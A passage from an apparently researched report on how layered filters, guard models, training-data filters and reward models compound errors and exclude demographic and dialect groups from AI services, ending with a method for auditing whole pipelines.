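At a cutoff of 18, a two-year bias more than doubles the share of 21-year-olds whom the software rejects. Raising the cutoff to 21 protects more children in both groups, but the software then rejects a quarter of group B's 25-year-olds. It would also tend to accept group A's children as adults more often than group B's. A single average error for the whole population would hide these effects. An operator that relies on facial estimates should therefore ask its supplier for error rates near the cutoff, separated by sex, skin tone and age, and for the size and direction of the errors.

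An adult whom the software misclassifies as a minor can correct the estimate with a government ID. ChatGPT's check accepts passports, driver's licenses, national ID cards, residency permits and some other documents, and the list varies by country. A misclassified adult without an accepted document could stay in the under-18 version indefinitely, even though every part of the system is working as its operator intended.

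## How errors combine when filters follow one another

A legitimate user reaches the core model only if every filter lets them through, so small error rates at each filter can combine to block many legitimate users. How many also depends on whether the filters wrongly block the same people or different people, which cannot be determined from each filter's pass rate alone.

### Multiplying pass rates

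In a pipeline of four gates, the chance that a legitimate user gets through is

P(through) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3)

P(1) is the pass rate at the first gate, and P(2 | 1) is the pass rate at the second gate among people who passed the first. Each later term is also a conditional pass rate, calculated only among people who passed all the earlier gates.

The calculation is simplest if failures are independent, meaning that passing one gate doesn't change a person's chance of passing the next. Each conditional rate then equals the rate the gate would have if it tested everyone. Suppose each of four gates passes 98 percent of group A and 92 percent of group B. Multiplying the rates shows that 92.2 percent of group A and 71.6 percent of group B reach the model. The gap is 6 percentage points at each gate but almost 21 points after all four. If a different engineer runs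 each gate, each could be satisfied with passing 92 percent of group B, even though more than a quarter of the group never reaches the model.

Failures at different gates may not be independent. For example, the language identifier and the toxicity screen may both misclassify text in the same dialect. Without independence, the separate pass rates give only a range for the overall pass rate. Each of the four gates would reject 8 percent of group B if it tested everyone. If each gate rejects different people, the losses add up to 32 percent and 68 percent get through. If every gate rejects the same people, 92 percent get through.

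| Overlap between failures | Group A gets through | Group B gets through |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 92.0% | 68.0% |
| As much as chance would produce | 92.2% | 71.6% |
| Complete | 98.0% | 92.0% |

The two ranges meet at 92 percent, so these pass rates are compatible with both no gap between the groups and a gap of 30 points. The figures for independent errors are near the bottom of each range because few people would fail two gates by chance when error rates are low.

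When the same people fail several gates, fewer people lose access overall, but their exclusion is harder to fix. If the same 8 percent of group B fail all four gates, repairing three gates lets none of them through. If each gate rejects a different 8 percent, repairing any one gate lets in 8 percent of the group.

### Two equal gates and an unequal pipeline

Suppose two gates would each pass 80 percent of group C and 80 percent of group D if they tested everyone. The same people fail both gates in group C, while nobody in group D fails both.

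| Out of 100 legitimate users | Group C | Group D |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pass the first gate | 80 | 80 |
| Would pass the second gate if it tested everyone | 80 | 80 |
| Get through both gates | 80 | 60 |
| Second gate's pass rate among people who reach it | 100% | 75% |

Each gate passes both groups at the same rate when tested alone, but the pipeline lets through 80 percent of one group and 60 percent of the other. Testing each gate separately on the same sample of people would find no difference between the groups. The difference would appear in the second gate's live traffic, because that gate receives only the people who passed the first.

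There would be a gap even without the unusual pattern in group D. If failures in that group were independent, 64 percent would get through, 16 points below group C.

### Evidence that failures overlap

Studies of a single gate cannot measure how much its errors overlap with those of other gates, because they don't follow the same people from one gate to the next. The closest evidence comes from comparisons of systems that do the same job. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, examined the outputs of commercial systems on 11 datasets. On a set of about 2,000 spoken commands, the recognizers from Microsoft, IBM and Google had error rates between 21.7 and 47.2 percent. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on about 2.7 percent of the commands, but they all failed on 12.9 percent.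 *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposes measuring overlap by dividing the observed rate by the expected one, which here gives nearly 5. All three systems also succeeded together more often than independence would predict.

When systems wrongly reject the same people, fewer people are accepted anywhere if they can choose between systems, but more get through if they must pass all of them. In an example from Toups and colleagues, three companies each wrongly reject two of ten great candidates. If they all reject the same two, those two get no offer, but if each company rejects different people, everyone gets an offer somewhere. If candidates instead had to pass all three companies in turn, eight would get through in the first case and only four in the second.

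More people get through a service when its gates wrongly reject the same people. A user rejected by one service can often try another, but if the services' errors overlap, some people are rejected by all of them. Ordinary improvements may do little for these people. When one of the commercial systems improved, on average only 10 percent of its newly correct answers were on items that both of the others had got wrong, although such items made up 27 percent of the errors it could have fixed.

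Overlap may also differ between groups. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten language models choose between pairs of invented job applicants, changing only the name and graduation date to signal race, gender and age. All ten models rejected the same 17.3 percent of applicants, and this share ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 percent across demographic groups. Part of that range reflects higher rejection rates for older applicants rather than greater overlap. Before the further training that turns them into assistants, the models jointly rejected only 5.6 percent.

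Shared errors could become a problem for gates as operators replace older classifiers with guard models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two language models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. But these figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't show how often two guard models would block the same harmless request.

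### Equal opportunity across a pipeline

A decision satisfies *equal opportunity* if qualified people have the same chance of acceptance whatever their group. For a gate, the qualified people are the legitimate users, so equal opportunity means equal pass rates. Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, studied when this property carries over from the stages of a decision to the final result. They used a more general definition, which lets an organization favor a minority to correct for a known bias. A decision satisfies (1 + ε)-equal opportunity if

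(1 + ε) × P(accepted | qualified, majority) ≤ P(accepted | qualified, minority)

With ε = 0, qualified members of the minority do at least as well as qualified members of the majority. With ε = 0.1, their chance is at least 10 percent higher.

The researchers proved that if the first stage satisfies this condition with ε and the second satisfies it with δ, the whole pipeline satisfies it with a factor of (1 + ε)(1 + δ). The proof multiplies the two conditional acceptance rates for each group. It needs three assumptions:

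- The first stage is fair to people who are qualified for the final outcome.
- The second stage is fair among the qualified people who passed the first.
- Nobody can get the final outcome without passing the first stage.

In their example, 90 people from a majority and 10 from a minority apply for two jobs, and the company interviews 20 of them. With no preference at either stage, it would interview 18 people from the majority and 2 from the minority on average. If it makes minority applicants three times as likely as majority applicants to get an interview, it interviews 15 and 5 on average, and hires 1.5 and 0.5. Applying the same preference only at the hiring stage gives the same average hires. But if the company makes minority applicants three times as likely to get an interview and then a third as likely to be hired, the two factors cancel out, and it hires 1.8 and 0.2 on average, in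 proportion to the applicants.

The two-gate example does not contradict the theorem, because the second assumption fails. Among people who reach the second gate, 75 percent of group D pass, compared with 100 percent of group C. An operator who wants to rely on the guarantee must therefore compare conditional pass rates, not the results of separate tests.

The first assumption is harder to meet, because an early stage often measures something other than what matters at the end. Bower and colleagues describe an applicant who has the skills for a job but has never had advice on writing a résumé. An interview stage that is fair to people with good résumés can still be unfair to people who could do the work.

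Bot filters have the same weakness. A filter might pass 99 percent of people with ordinary browsers and 50 percent of people with unusual ones, regardless of group. If 5 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B use unusual browsers, the filter passes 96.6 percent of group A and 89.2 percent of group B. It is equally accurate for ordinary browsers in both groups, but it does not give the groups equal opportunity under the operator's policy, which allows people with either kind of browser.

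### Similar people in different company

Group averages can hide unequal treatment of individuals. *Individual fairness* requires similar people to have similar chances of a good outcome. It uses a measure of how much two people differ for the purpose at hand, from 0 (equivalent) to 1 (completely different). In the strictest form, their chances cannot differ by more than that number. Two applicants who differ by 0.1 may have chances of 50 and 60 percent, but not 50 and 70.

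Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, applied this standard to a pipeline that first selects a group of people, called a cohort, and then scores each member. The selection is individually fair if similar people have similar chances of being selected. The scoring is fair within a cohort if similar members get similar scores. The researchers proved that a pipeline can meet both conditions and still treat similar people arbitrarily differently.

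The proof divides everyone into teams, and the company picks one team at random. With two teams, everyone has a 50 percent chance of selection. The company then promotes all of team one if it picked that team, and nobody if it picked team two. Both stages meet their conditions, because everyone is equally likely to be selected and teammates always get the same result. But a person on team one has a 50 percent chance of promotion, while an equally qualified person on team two has none.

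This can also happen without a deliberately unfair rule. Suppose a company places its strongest minority employees together for mutual support, gives every other team one strong member of the majority, and promotes the best person on each team. The strong minority employees compete with one another, so fewer of them get promoted. In a numerical example from the same work, two people both have a qualification score of 0.8, but one has a 35 percent chance of promotion and the other has a 57 percent chance, because the first has stronger teammates.

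An auditor who checked either stage alone would find nothing wrong in these cases. Checking the average quality of the teams would not be enough either. A company could give every team the same average and still place each minority employee alongside a slightly stronger member of the majority, who would then tend to get the promotion. The auditor would have to compare the final chances of similar people across all the teams they might have joined.

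Dwork and colleagues also show that a fair selection followed by fair scoring gives a fair result if the second stage scores each person without regard to who else is in the cohort. A toxicity screen that scores one message at a time meets this condition. But under a rate limit on a shared IP address, a person's chance of being blocked depends on how many requests others at that address send. Similarly, if an operator keeps adjusting a filter's threshold to flag the most suspicious 1 percent of arriving traffic, changes at an earlier filter would change who gets flagged.

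In AI services, however, a single gate often violates individual fairness. If all legitimate users count as equivalent, each gate must give them all the same chance of passing. A filter that always blocks Tor users violates this requirement, even if Tor users make up the same share of every demographic group. The theorem on separate scoring therefore offers little reassurance about gates that consistently and wrongly block the same people.

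### The cost of fairness at every stage

An operator could require equal treatment at each gate or only at the end. *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection* (Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues, 2019) compares these policies for processes such as hiring, where the decision-maker learns more about the candidates at each stage and has a limited number of places. Its fairness criteria include equal opportunity and demographic parity, which requires the same share of each group to succeed, whether or not its members are qualified.

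Under demographic parity, a process is *locally fair* if every stage passes the same share of each group among the people who reach it, and *globally fair* if the same share of each group succeeds at the end. A locally fair process is also globally fair, because multiplying equal pass rates gives equal totals, but a globally fair process need not be locally fair. Suppose the first stage passes 80 percent of group A and 60 percent of group B, and the second passes 75 percent of the remaining members of A and all the remaining members of B. Then 60 percent of each group succeeds, even though the pass rates differed at both stages.

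The researchers measured quality by precision, the share of selected people who were good choices. The *price of local fairness* is the best precision possible under global fairness divided by the best under local fairness. This ratio cannot be below 1, because local fairness adds constraints. In two-stage experiments on data about income, credit and criminal reoffending, it reached 1.6, which means local fairness lowered the best possible precision by 37.5 percent. The ratio was usually higher when the decision-maker learned a person's group only at the second stage, perhaps because a locally fair first stage then had to be cautious, while a globally fair process could correct first-stage errors later.

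A globally fair process could still be very unequal before its final stage. In some experiments, the first-stage selection rates of the two groups differed by as much as 60 percentage points. The researchers found that hiding group membership at the first stage usually made a globally fair process more equal at that stage.

These results depend on a fixed number of places. In hiring, a job that one person doesn't get can go to another, so a later stage can correct an earlier imbalance by choosing more people from the disadvantaged group. An AI service usually has no such limit, and a later gate can't bring back people an earlier one has blocked. In the 60 percent example, the second gate equalizes the groups only by blocking a quarter of group A's remaining members. If those members are legitimate users, this harms them without helping anyone in group B.

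Research on systems that choose content for users points to the same limit. Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues (2024), in *From Models to Systems*, proved that if the first stage of a recommendation system finds worse items for one group, a gap remains even when every later stage works as well as possible. *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) similarly argues that later stages of a document search can't recover a document that the first stage left out. But it also argues that correcting one component can be enough to make the final output fair. For gates that block people, this means correcting the gate that blocks them.

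Two groups can also get equal final results after unequal effort. In *Beyond Outcome Gaps*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulated a hiring committee with language models and recorded more than 311,000 evaluations of matched résumés. Final hiring rates were fairly balanced, but a career gap often led the models to write suspicious private assessments and ask for skeptical follow-up. New instructions aimed at these problems cut the researchers' measure of unequal burden by 72.3 percent and changed the hiring rate by only 1.86 percentage points. The measure relies partly on keyword matching, so the exact reduction is uncertain. The equivalent in an AI service would be two groups that get answers equally often, although one has to solve more puzzles, repeat more questions and submit more identity documents.

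### Retrying, rephrasing and leaving

The selection models count one attempt per person, but someone who fails at an AI service can often try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. In the four-gate pipeline, a second attempt raises the chance of success from 92.2 to 99.4 percent for group A and from 71.6 to 92.0 percent for group B.

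Retries help much less if the same people fail every time. DataDome flagged every request from the Brave browser after roughly the first ten, so reloading the page would not have helped. In the extreme case, where a gate always passes the same 80 percent of a group and fails the rest, retries leave the share that gets through at 80 percent. If each member instead had an independent 80 percent chance on every attempt, 96 percent would get through within two attempts.

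Groups with the same average pass rate can have different results after a retry. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) gives an example in which every member of one group has a 75 percent chance of success, while half of another group has a 50 percent chance and the other half always succeeds. Both groups average 75 percent on the first attempt, but after two attempts the averages are 93.75 and 87.5 percent. The retry still helps the people with the lowest chance, raising their success rate from 50 to 75 percent. The gap between the averages reflects differences between individuals that existed before the retry.

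People can also change what they send. Rephrasing may get a harmless question past a toxicity screen, and speaking slowly may help a speech recognizer. Repeated attempts are not independent, because a person who understands why the first one failed has a better chance on the second. People who are excluded without being told don't know that there is anything to change.

Some people will give up instead of retrying. If half of those who fail the four-gate pipeline do so and the other half try once more, the success rates are 95.8 percent for group A and 81.8 percent for group B, assuming attempts are independent. Most of group B's benefit from retrying depends on its members' patience, which repeated failures may reduce over time. *From Models to Systems* treats visits as unrelated in its recommendation model and calls this a major limitation, because a single bad experience can drive a user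 away.

### Gates that change what comes next

The formula for conditional pass rates still holds when a gate alters an input, but later gates receive the altered version. Suppose a speech recognizer garbles 2 percent of group A's requests and 10 percent of group B's. A toxicity screen blocks 1 percent of correct transcripts and 10 percent of garbled ones, whichever group they come from. The core model gives a useful answer to 95 percent of the correct transcripts it receives and 40 percent of the garbled ones.

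| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Requests blocked by the toxicity screen | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Requests that end in a useful answer | 92.9% | 88.2% |

The screen would treat the groups equally in a test on correct text, but in use it blocks group B more than one and a half times as often. Most of group B's extra failures aren't counted as blocks, because the garbled request gets through and produces a useless answer. For a pipeline like this, the *end-to-end success rate*, the share of all legitimate attempts that end in a useful answer, is a more accurate measure than the share that passes the filters.

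Real safeguards can interact strongly. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) placed seven safeguards around a small language model and measured how often the system refused harmless prompts. Based on separate tests of each safeguard, they estimated a refusal rate of 60 percent, but the assembled system refused 83 percent, probably because some safeguards changed the prompt or added instructions before the next one acted. The test used an old model and an unusually long chain, so the size of the error may not apply to commercial services.

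Combining components can make the result better as well as worse. *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (2025) tested groups of language models that made joint decisions on income and credit data. One group was more biased than any of its three members, and another was less biased than all of its members. *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied pipelines where models pass work to one another and also found shifts in the results that the models' separate behavior did not explain. Both studies concern models making a decision together, which is a looser arrangement than a chain of gates. But their results are consistent with Dwork and Ilvento's conclusion that testing components separately cannot establish whether the whole system is fair.

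## Why usage logs and training data under-represent the people excluded

An operator usually judges its core model by the conversations the model has had, counting how many ended in a useful answer and comparing the results by group. People blocked by an upstream filter have no conversations to count, so the comparison can show equal results even when the groups are served unequally.

### A model that looks fair in its logs

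Suppose 1,000 legitimate users from each of two groups try a service. The gates let through 950 people from group A and 700 from group B. The core model gives a useful answer to 90 percent of the people who reach it in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Legitimate users who try | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reach the core model | 950 | 700 |
| Get a useful answer | 855 | 630 |
| Success rate in the model's logs | 90% | 90% |
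| End-to-end success rate | 85.5% | 63% |

The logs are accurate, but their 90 percent figure is based only on people who reached the model. The end-to-end rate also counts those who tried and failed to reach it. Group B made up half of the people who tried but only 42 percent of the logged users, so an operator who ranks problems by the number of users affected will give group B's problems less weight.

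Fixing the gates can make the system look worse in the logs. Suppose engineers fix them so that everyone in group B gets through, but the 300 people who used to be excluded are harder to help, and only half of them get a useful answer. Group B's end-to-end success rate rises from 63 to 78 percent, but its success rate in the logs falls from 90 to 78 percent, so a team that watched only the logs might undo the fix.

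### Outcomes the operator never sees

Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, in which an outcome is known only for the cases that an earlier decision let through. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) gives the example of a university, which learns whether students get good grades only if it admits them. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the formal treatment in machine learning to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. Medical researchers described a closely related problem in 1983, when they showed that a diagnostic test's measured accuracy can be wrong if only selected patients then have the definitive test. The problem also occurs in lending, hiring and social media moderation, according to *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024).

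When a gate blocks someone, the operator doesn't know whether that person was a legitimate user, though there is a true answer. Whether the core model would have helped them has no answer, because the conversation never took place. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) covers both situations and notes that some comparisons need neither piece of information. An operator who knows which group each user belongs to can calculate what share of each group a gate blocked, but can't calculate the false positive rate without finding out which of the blocked people were legitimate.

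In the example, outcomes are missing for the people who were blocked, and the model might have helped all or none of them. If no one had been blocked, its success rate would therefore have been between 85.5 and 90.5 percent for group A and between 63 and 93 percent for group B. The ranges overlap, so the logs cannot establish which group the model itself serves better. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses similar reasoning to examine whether any possible set of missing outcomes would make an algorithm's balance of accuracy and fairness the best achievable.

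Lenders can't observe whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so they often estimate it by extrapolating from accepted applicants. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes this practice, called reject inference. Extrapolating this way is risky for a filter such as a speech recognizer, because the people it transcribes badly often speak differently from those it transcribes well, and the logs contain few comparable speakers. Where letting flagged requests through poses little risk, admitting a random sample of them would provide real outcomes.

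### People the logs miss or misdescribe

A gate can log the requests it blocks, but a person who gives up may leave only a failed request, or a short session that looks like a satisfied customer leaving. Many participants in Liang and Wassink's survey reported giving up on voice technology, and outside Atlanta 69 percent said they finish the task by hand. Their paper also cites earlier work in which about 76 percent of people who found voice assistants too much effort or worry never went back to them.

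Other people change how they speak. In Atlanta, 58 percent of participants said they modify their speech or switch to another way of speaking, and one said, "I wish I could just speak normally." At the other sites, 60 percent change their words. Across all four sites, 27 percent imitate the voice assistant and 22 percent ask someone else to operate the device. The resulting recordings contain more standard speech or another person's voice. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) also raises the possibility that often-misheard speakers shift toward speech the recognizer handles better. A recognizer tested on such recordings would appear to work better for the group than it does on their everyday speech.

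People who were never offered the service in their language do not appear in any log. Suppose another 250 people in group B would have used the service but speak only a language it does not support. Counting them would make group B's success rate 630 out of 1,250, or 50.4 percent. The operator would have to learn about them from a source outside the service, such as a census.

### From missing feedback to later training

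Operators can also use conversations and ratings to train the next model. Suppose group B is 10 percent of the people who try a service, and the pass rates are again 95 percent for group A and 70 percent for group B. Of every 1,000 people who try, 855 from group A and 70 from group B get through, so group B supplies 7.6 percent of the conversations. If half of those 70 people adapt their language to be understood, only 3.8 percent of the conversations show how group B normally speaks or writes. A model trained on them might serve group B worse, more of its members might leave, and the next round of data would contain even less of their language.

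Researchers have shown parts of this loop. Measuring a system only on cases with known outcomes can give badly biased results, and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* cites 2022 research showing that uneven medical testing can produce systematically biased training labels. The survey shows that people adapt and leave. The rest is inference, because none of these studies traces the effect of blocked users' missing feedback on a later assistant or measures how much worse the assistant became. Also, much of the data used to teach models which answers people prefer comes from paid workers, and gates on live services cannot explain gaps in that data.

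### Filters on training text

A model's pre-training text goes through filters much like those that screen users. Developers often start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and remove pages that appear to be in the wrong language, toxic or poorly written. Developers have run Perspective API, for example, on both training data and live comments. Such filters remove a lot of spam and abuse, and toxicity filters make a model less likely to produce unsafe text.

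In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied whose writing these filters discard. They collected 10.3 million websites that had an "about" page and used that page to identify the owner's interests, occupation and country. They then ran four language identifiers and six quality filters on another page from each site. Most of the quality filters scored how closely a page resembled a chosen collection, such as Wikipedia or pages that Reddit users had linked to.

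For most filters, the researchers simulated two policies: discarding the lowest-scoring tenth of pages and keeping only the highest-scoring tenth. The filter based on Reddit links discarded 31 percent of home inspectors' pages under the first policy and kept 43 percent of game developers' pages under the second. If it had treated occupations alike, both figures would have been about 10 percent. Nearly all the filters favored individuals over organizations, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

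The language identifier CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page linked to Eastern Asia as one linked to Northern Europe. Many Eastern Asian sites were product catalogs, which filters tend to score low, but Asian pages still had the lowest scores on all four identifiers after the researchers controlled for topic and length. Some pages contained local names that the identifiers misread, and others included a translation of the English text.

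*AboutMe* is itself subject to the kind of filtering it studies. Its collection includes only pages that another language identifier, fastText, scored above 0.5 for English. The study therefore excludes English pages that fastText failed to recognize, so the true regional gaps may be wider.

Block lists of offensive words can remove a much larger share of a dialect than of other text. C4, a widely used training collection, exists in versions with and without such a list. Deas and colleagues counted 395 million documents without the list and 365 million with it, a loss of 8 percent. Among documents that a classifier labeled as African American English, the loss was 37 percent. But the classifier is unreliable. Native speakers who checked a sample found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the texts, and many of the rest were lists of search terms and artists' names. Even without the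 list, only about one document in 900 had the label, so the choice of websites probably matters more than the filter.

### Removing harm and removing women

Some filters also remove text about particular groups, whoever wrote it. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers had become less open about how they filter harmful text. The reports on GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, for example, did not mention such filtering. The researchers therefore tested seven published methods on five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 English documents. They matched people named in the text to Wikidata, a public database, to find their gender and origin. The "post-colonial" origin category includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

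The table gives the percentage of mentions that each filter removed.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| profanity-check | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| fastText toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
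| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Similarity to pages linked on Reddit | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering for harm increases the under-representation of women. Their figures support this for most of the first five filters, but the effect on the whole collection is small. Women accounted for 21.5 percent of mentions before filtering and 21.2 percent after the Shutterstock list, the harm filter that removed the most text. The quality filters removed far more text but raised women's share, to 24.7 percent for the one based on Reddit links. Most of the imbalance predates the filtering, and some of it comes from the matching method, because Wikidata lists more men.

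Part of the gap comes from what the text is about. The Shutterstock list contains sexual vocabulary, and among Western women, the occupation the harm filters removed most often was "pornographic actor." A developer who used quality filters instead would keep most of the harmful text, since the Wikipedia filter kept 85 percent of all sentences and about 90 percent of those that other filters had flagged as harmful.

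### Comparing training filters with guard models

If training filters and guard models react to the same words, the filters could remove text about a group before training, and the guard models could then block users who mention that group. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues looked for this overlap in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (June 2026) by running four training filters and three guard models on web sentences that mentioned a gender or a region of origin.

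The guard models agreed moderately with the Shutterstock list and only weakly with the other filters. The next table shows the percentage of sentences about each group that five of the systems flagged.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shutterstock word list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Dolma toxicity classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
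| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |

The researchers write that all the systems over-flag marginalized groups, but the Dolma classifier and the Hatebase list flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones. The HateBERT filter flagged almost nothing.

The rates are also far higher than they would be for typical sentences, because they cover only the 72,659 sentences that at least one training filter had flagged. Among 257,210 sentences from the same documents that no filter had flagged, each guard model flagged between 1.5 and 4.2 percent. If most sentences about transgender people entered the sample because they contained sexual words, the guard models may have flagged them for those words too. The results do not establish how a guard model treats an ordinary sentence about a transgender person.

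In the most extreme result, Llama Guard flagged 95.9 percent of sentences mentioning Central America, compared with 26.2 percent for other regions. This result needs the same caution, because a rate that high could come from a batch of nearly identical pages, such as adult sites that list nationalities, rather than from ordinary writing about Guatemala or Panama.

Two linguistics students then judged 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5 percent of what the filters flagged and 91.3 percent of what the guard models flagged. The Dolma classifier had flagged a sentence about how to examine a wart, and Qwen3Guard had labeled it controversial. One student wanted to keep it because people with warts would otherwise lose health information.

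These percentages are not error rates for the whole web, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students gave different answers on 15 percent of them. The students were also deciding whether to keep a document for training, not whether a chatbot should answer a message. The audit is good evidence that guard models and a common word list react to some of the same text, but it did not test whether removing that text makes a model worse for the people it describes.

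### Reward models and dialect

A *reward model* scores answers during alignment training by predicting which ones people would prefer. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American English, which they call African American Language. They used software to rewrite 1,843 prompts, along with a better and a worse answer to each, in the dialect. A reward model was correct if it gave the better answer a higher score.

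All 17 models were less accurate on the rewritten text, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One prompt was a request for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal higher in standard English, but in the dialect version it scored the answer that revealed the PIN higher.

The 4-point figure comes from an artificial test. Speakers who checked the phonetic part of the rewriting software found that its output kept the meaning but sounded only moderately natural. The test also rewrote the answers in dialect, while most chatbots reply in standard English, so the drop could be smaller in practice. When the researchers compared matched texts written by people, six reward models scored the standard version higher, nine scored the dialect version higher and two showed no clear preference. African American English was rare in the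 preference data they examined, which could plausibly explain the lower accuracy, but they did not test this by training a model with more of it.

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, also found an inconsistent pattern when ten reward models scored the same correct answer to a question asked in standard or African American English. The differences in score were small, and their direction varied by subject. On average, the answer scored higher with the standard English question for algorithm problems and with the African American English question for logic and planning.

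The language models themselves showed a clearer gap. In Yang's tests, nine small models lost about 3 percentage points of accuracy when reasoning questions were written in African American English. Random typos and translation into other languages lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. The gap also appeared in larger models, including GPT-5.5. Splitting the text into single letters did not close it, so the way models divide words into pieces does not fully explain it. Yang trained no models, so the tests do not establish the cause.

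Models can also favor standard English in what they write. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that, even after text in African American English, six models all gave a standard English continuation a higher probability than one in the dialect. Results varied more when the models had to choose between the two, and Gemma-3 picked the dialect 63 percent of the time. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which African American English speakers preferred a chatbot that used standard English, so replying that way is not always a failure, and it is a smaller concern than misunderstanding the question.

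Opening every gate could therefore remove most of the difference in service, but not necessarily all of it. Suppose the core model in the first example helped 90 percent of the people who reached it from group A and 87 percent from group B. The end-to-end gap would be 24.6 percentage points with the gates in place. Admitting every legitimate user would reduce it to 3 points, and closing it further would require changes to the model.

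## How to test the whole pipeline

Usage logs leave out many of the people a gate excludes, so a test of the whole pipeline has to start with attempts the tester chooses in advance. The tester follows each attempt to its end and counts the failures, whether or not the service recorded them. Hsu and colleagues take a similar approach to recommendation systems, measuring fairness by what each group of users finally receives.

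### An audit of Amazon's shopping assistant

*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) describes an audit that anyone with access to the chatbot can carry out. The auditor collects realistic prompts, rewrites them in several dialects, sends every version to the chatbot and compares the quality of the responses.

Researchers tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, using questions Amazon had published as examples. They used software to rewrite each question in Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English. They also made less formal versions, without capitals or punctuation or with added typos. They entered the resulting 720 prompts by hand in Amazon's app, so they tested the language model together with the product search.

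Amazon's Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers to prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than in standard English, and typos widened the gap. Much of the trouble came from prompts that left out the verb "to be." When a question about a specific product included the verb, Rufus got 6 of 108 wrong (6 percent). When the question left it out, as in "This jacket machine washable?", Rufus got 25 of 36 wrong (69 percent), because it searched for other products instead of answering. The 720 prompts came from only about 30 original questions, so other questions could give quite different percentages, but the difference is large enough to give Amazon a specific fault to fix.

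The audit does not show whether the language model or the search component caused the errors. It also used one account and typed text, so it could not detect errors by a bot filter or speech recognizer.

### Seven steps

A test of a full pipeline needs more steps, because it has to find where each attempt failed.

1. List every gate and what it can do to an input: allow, block, alter, delay or reroute it. Note who runs the gate, its version and threshold, and what happens when it is down. Include gates that other companies supply.
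2. Define a legitimate attempt and a useful answer before collecting data. Reviewers who cannot see the gates' decisions should check each request against the operator's policy. What counts as useful depends on the service. Withholding a direct answer is a failure for a shopping assistant but may be correct for a tutoring chatbot. The tester must also decide how many retries to allow and whether an answer from a fallback model counts.
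3. Choose the groups and recruit real speakers and users. Known weaknesses suggest whom to include, such as people who stutter for a speech recognizer and customers of networks with shared addresses for a bot filter. Participants should use their own devices and connections, since a test from the operator's office would miss most errors by the bot filter.
4. Send matched requests through the live system. Everyone gets the same tasks, such as finding out the daily limit for paracetamol, and puts them in their own words. The settings must be the ones customers get, because a recognizer can perform well on complete recordings and badly on short chunks.
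5. Record each gate's input, output, score and action under one identifier that follows the attempt. Ask participants what they saw, too, because a failed page may leave no record. The log should separate filter blocks from model refusals, as the researchers did for BioSecBench-Refusal.
6. Report the end-to-end success rate for each group, along with each gate's conditional pass rate, the number of retries and the time taken.
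7. Bypass one gate at a time and repeat the test. The tester might exempt participants' accounts from the bot filter, or give the core model a human transcript instead of the recognizer's. The change in each group's success rate shows how much that gate costs the group.

The tester should also send requests that the policy forbids and count how many get through. Otherwise, switching the gates off would be the easiest way to improve the results. Sabadin and colleagues recommend pairing each harmful case with a harmless one that looks as similar as possible, so that a filter cannot score well by reacting to certain words. The tester should run any bypass test that uses forbidden requests in a closed copy of the system.

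### Matched texts and synthetic voices

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so testers often use substitutes. The cheapest is a pair of texts with the same content in two dialects, as in the study of image prompts. If a filter consistently treats the two texts differently, the wording must be the cause.

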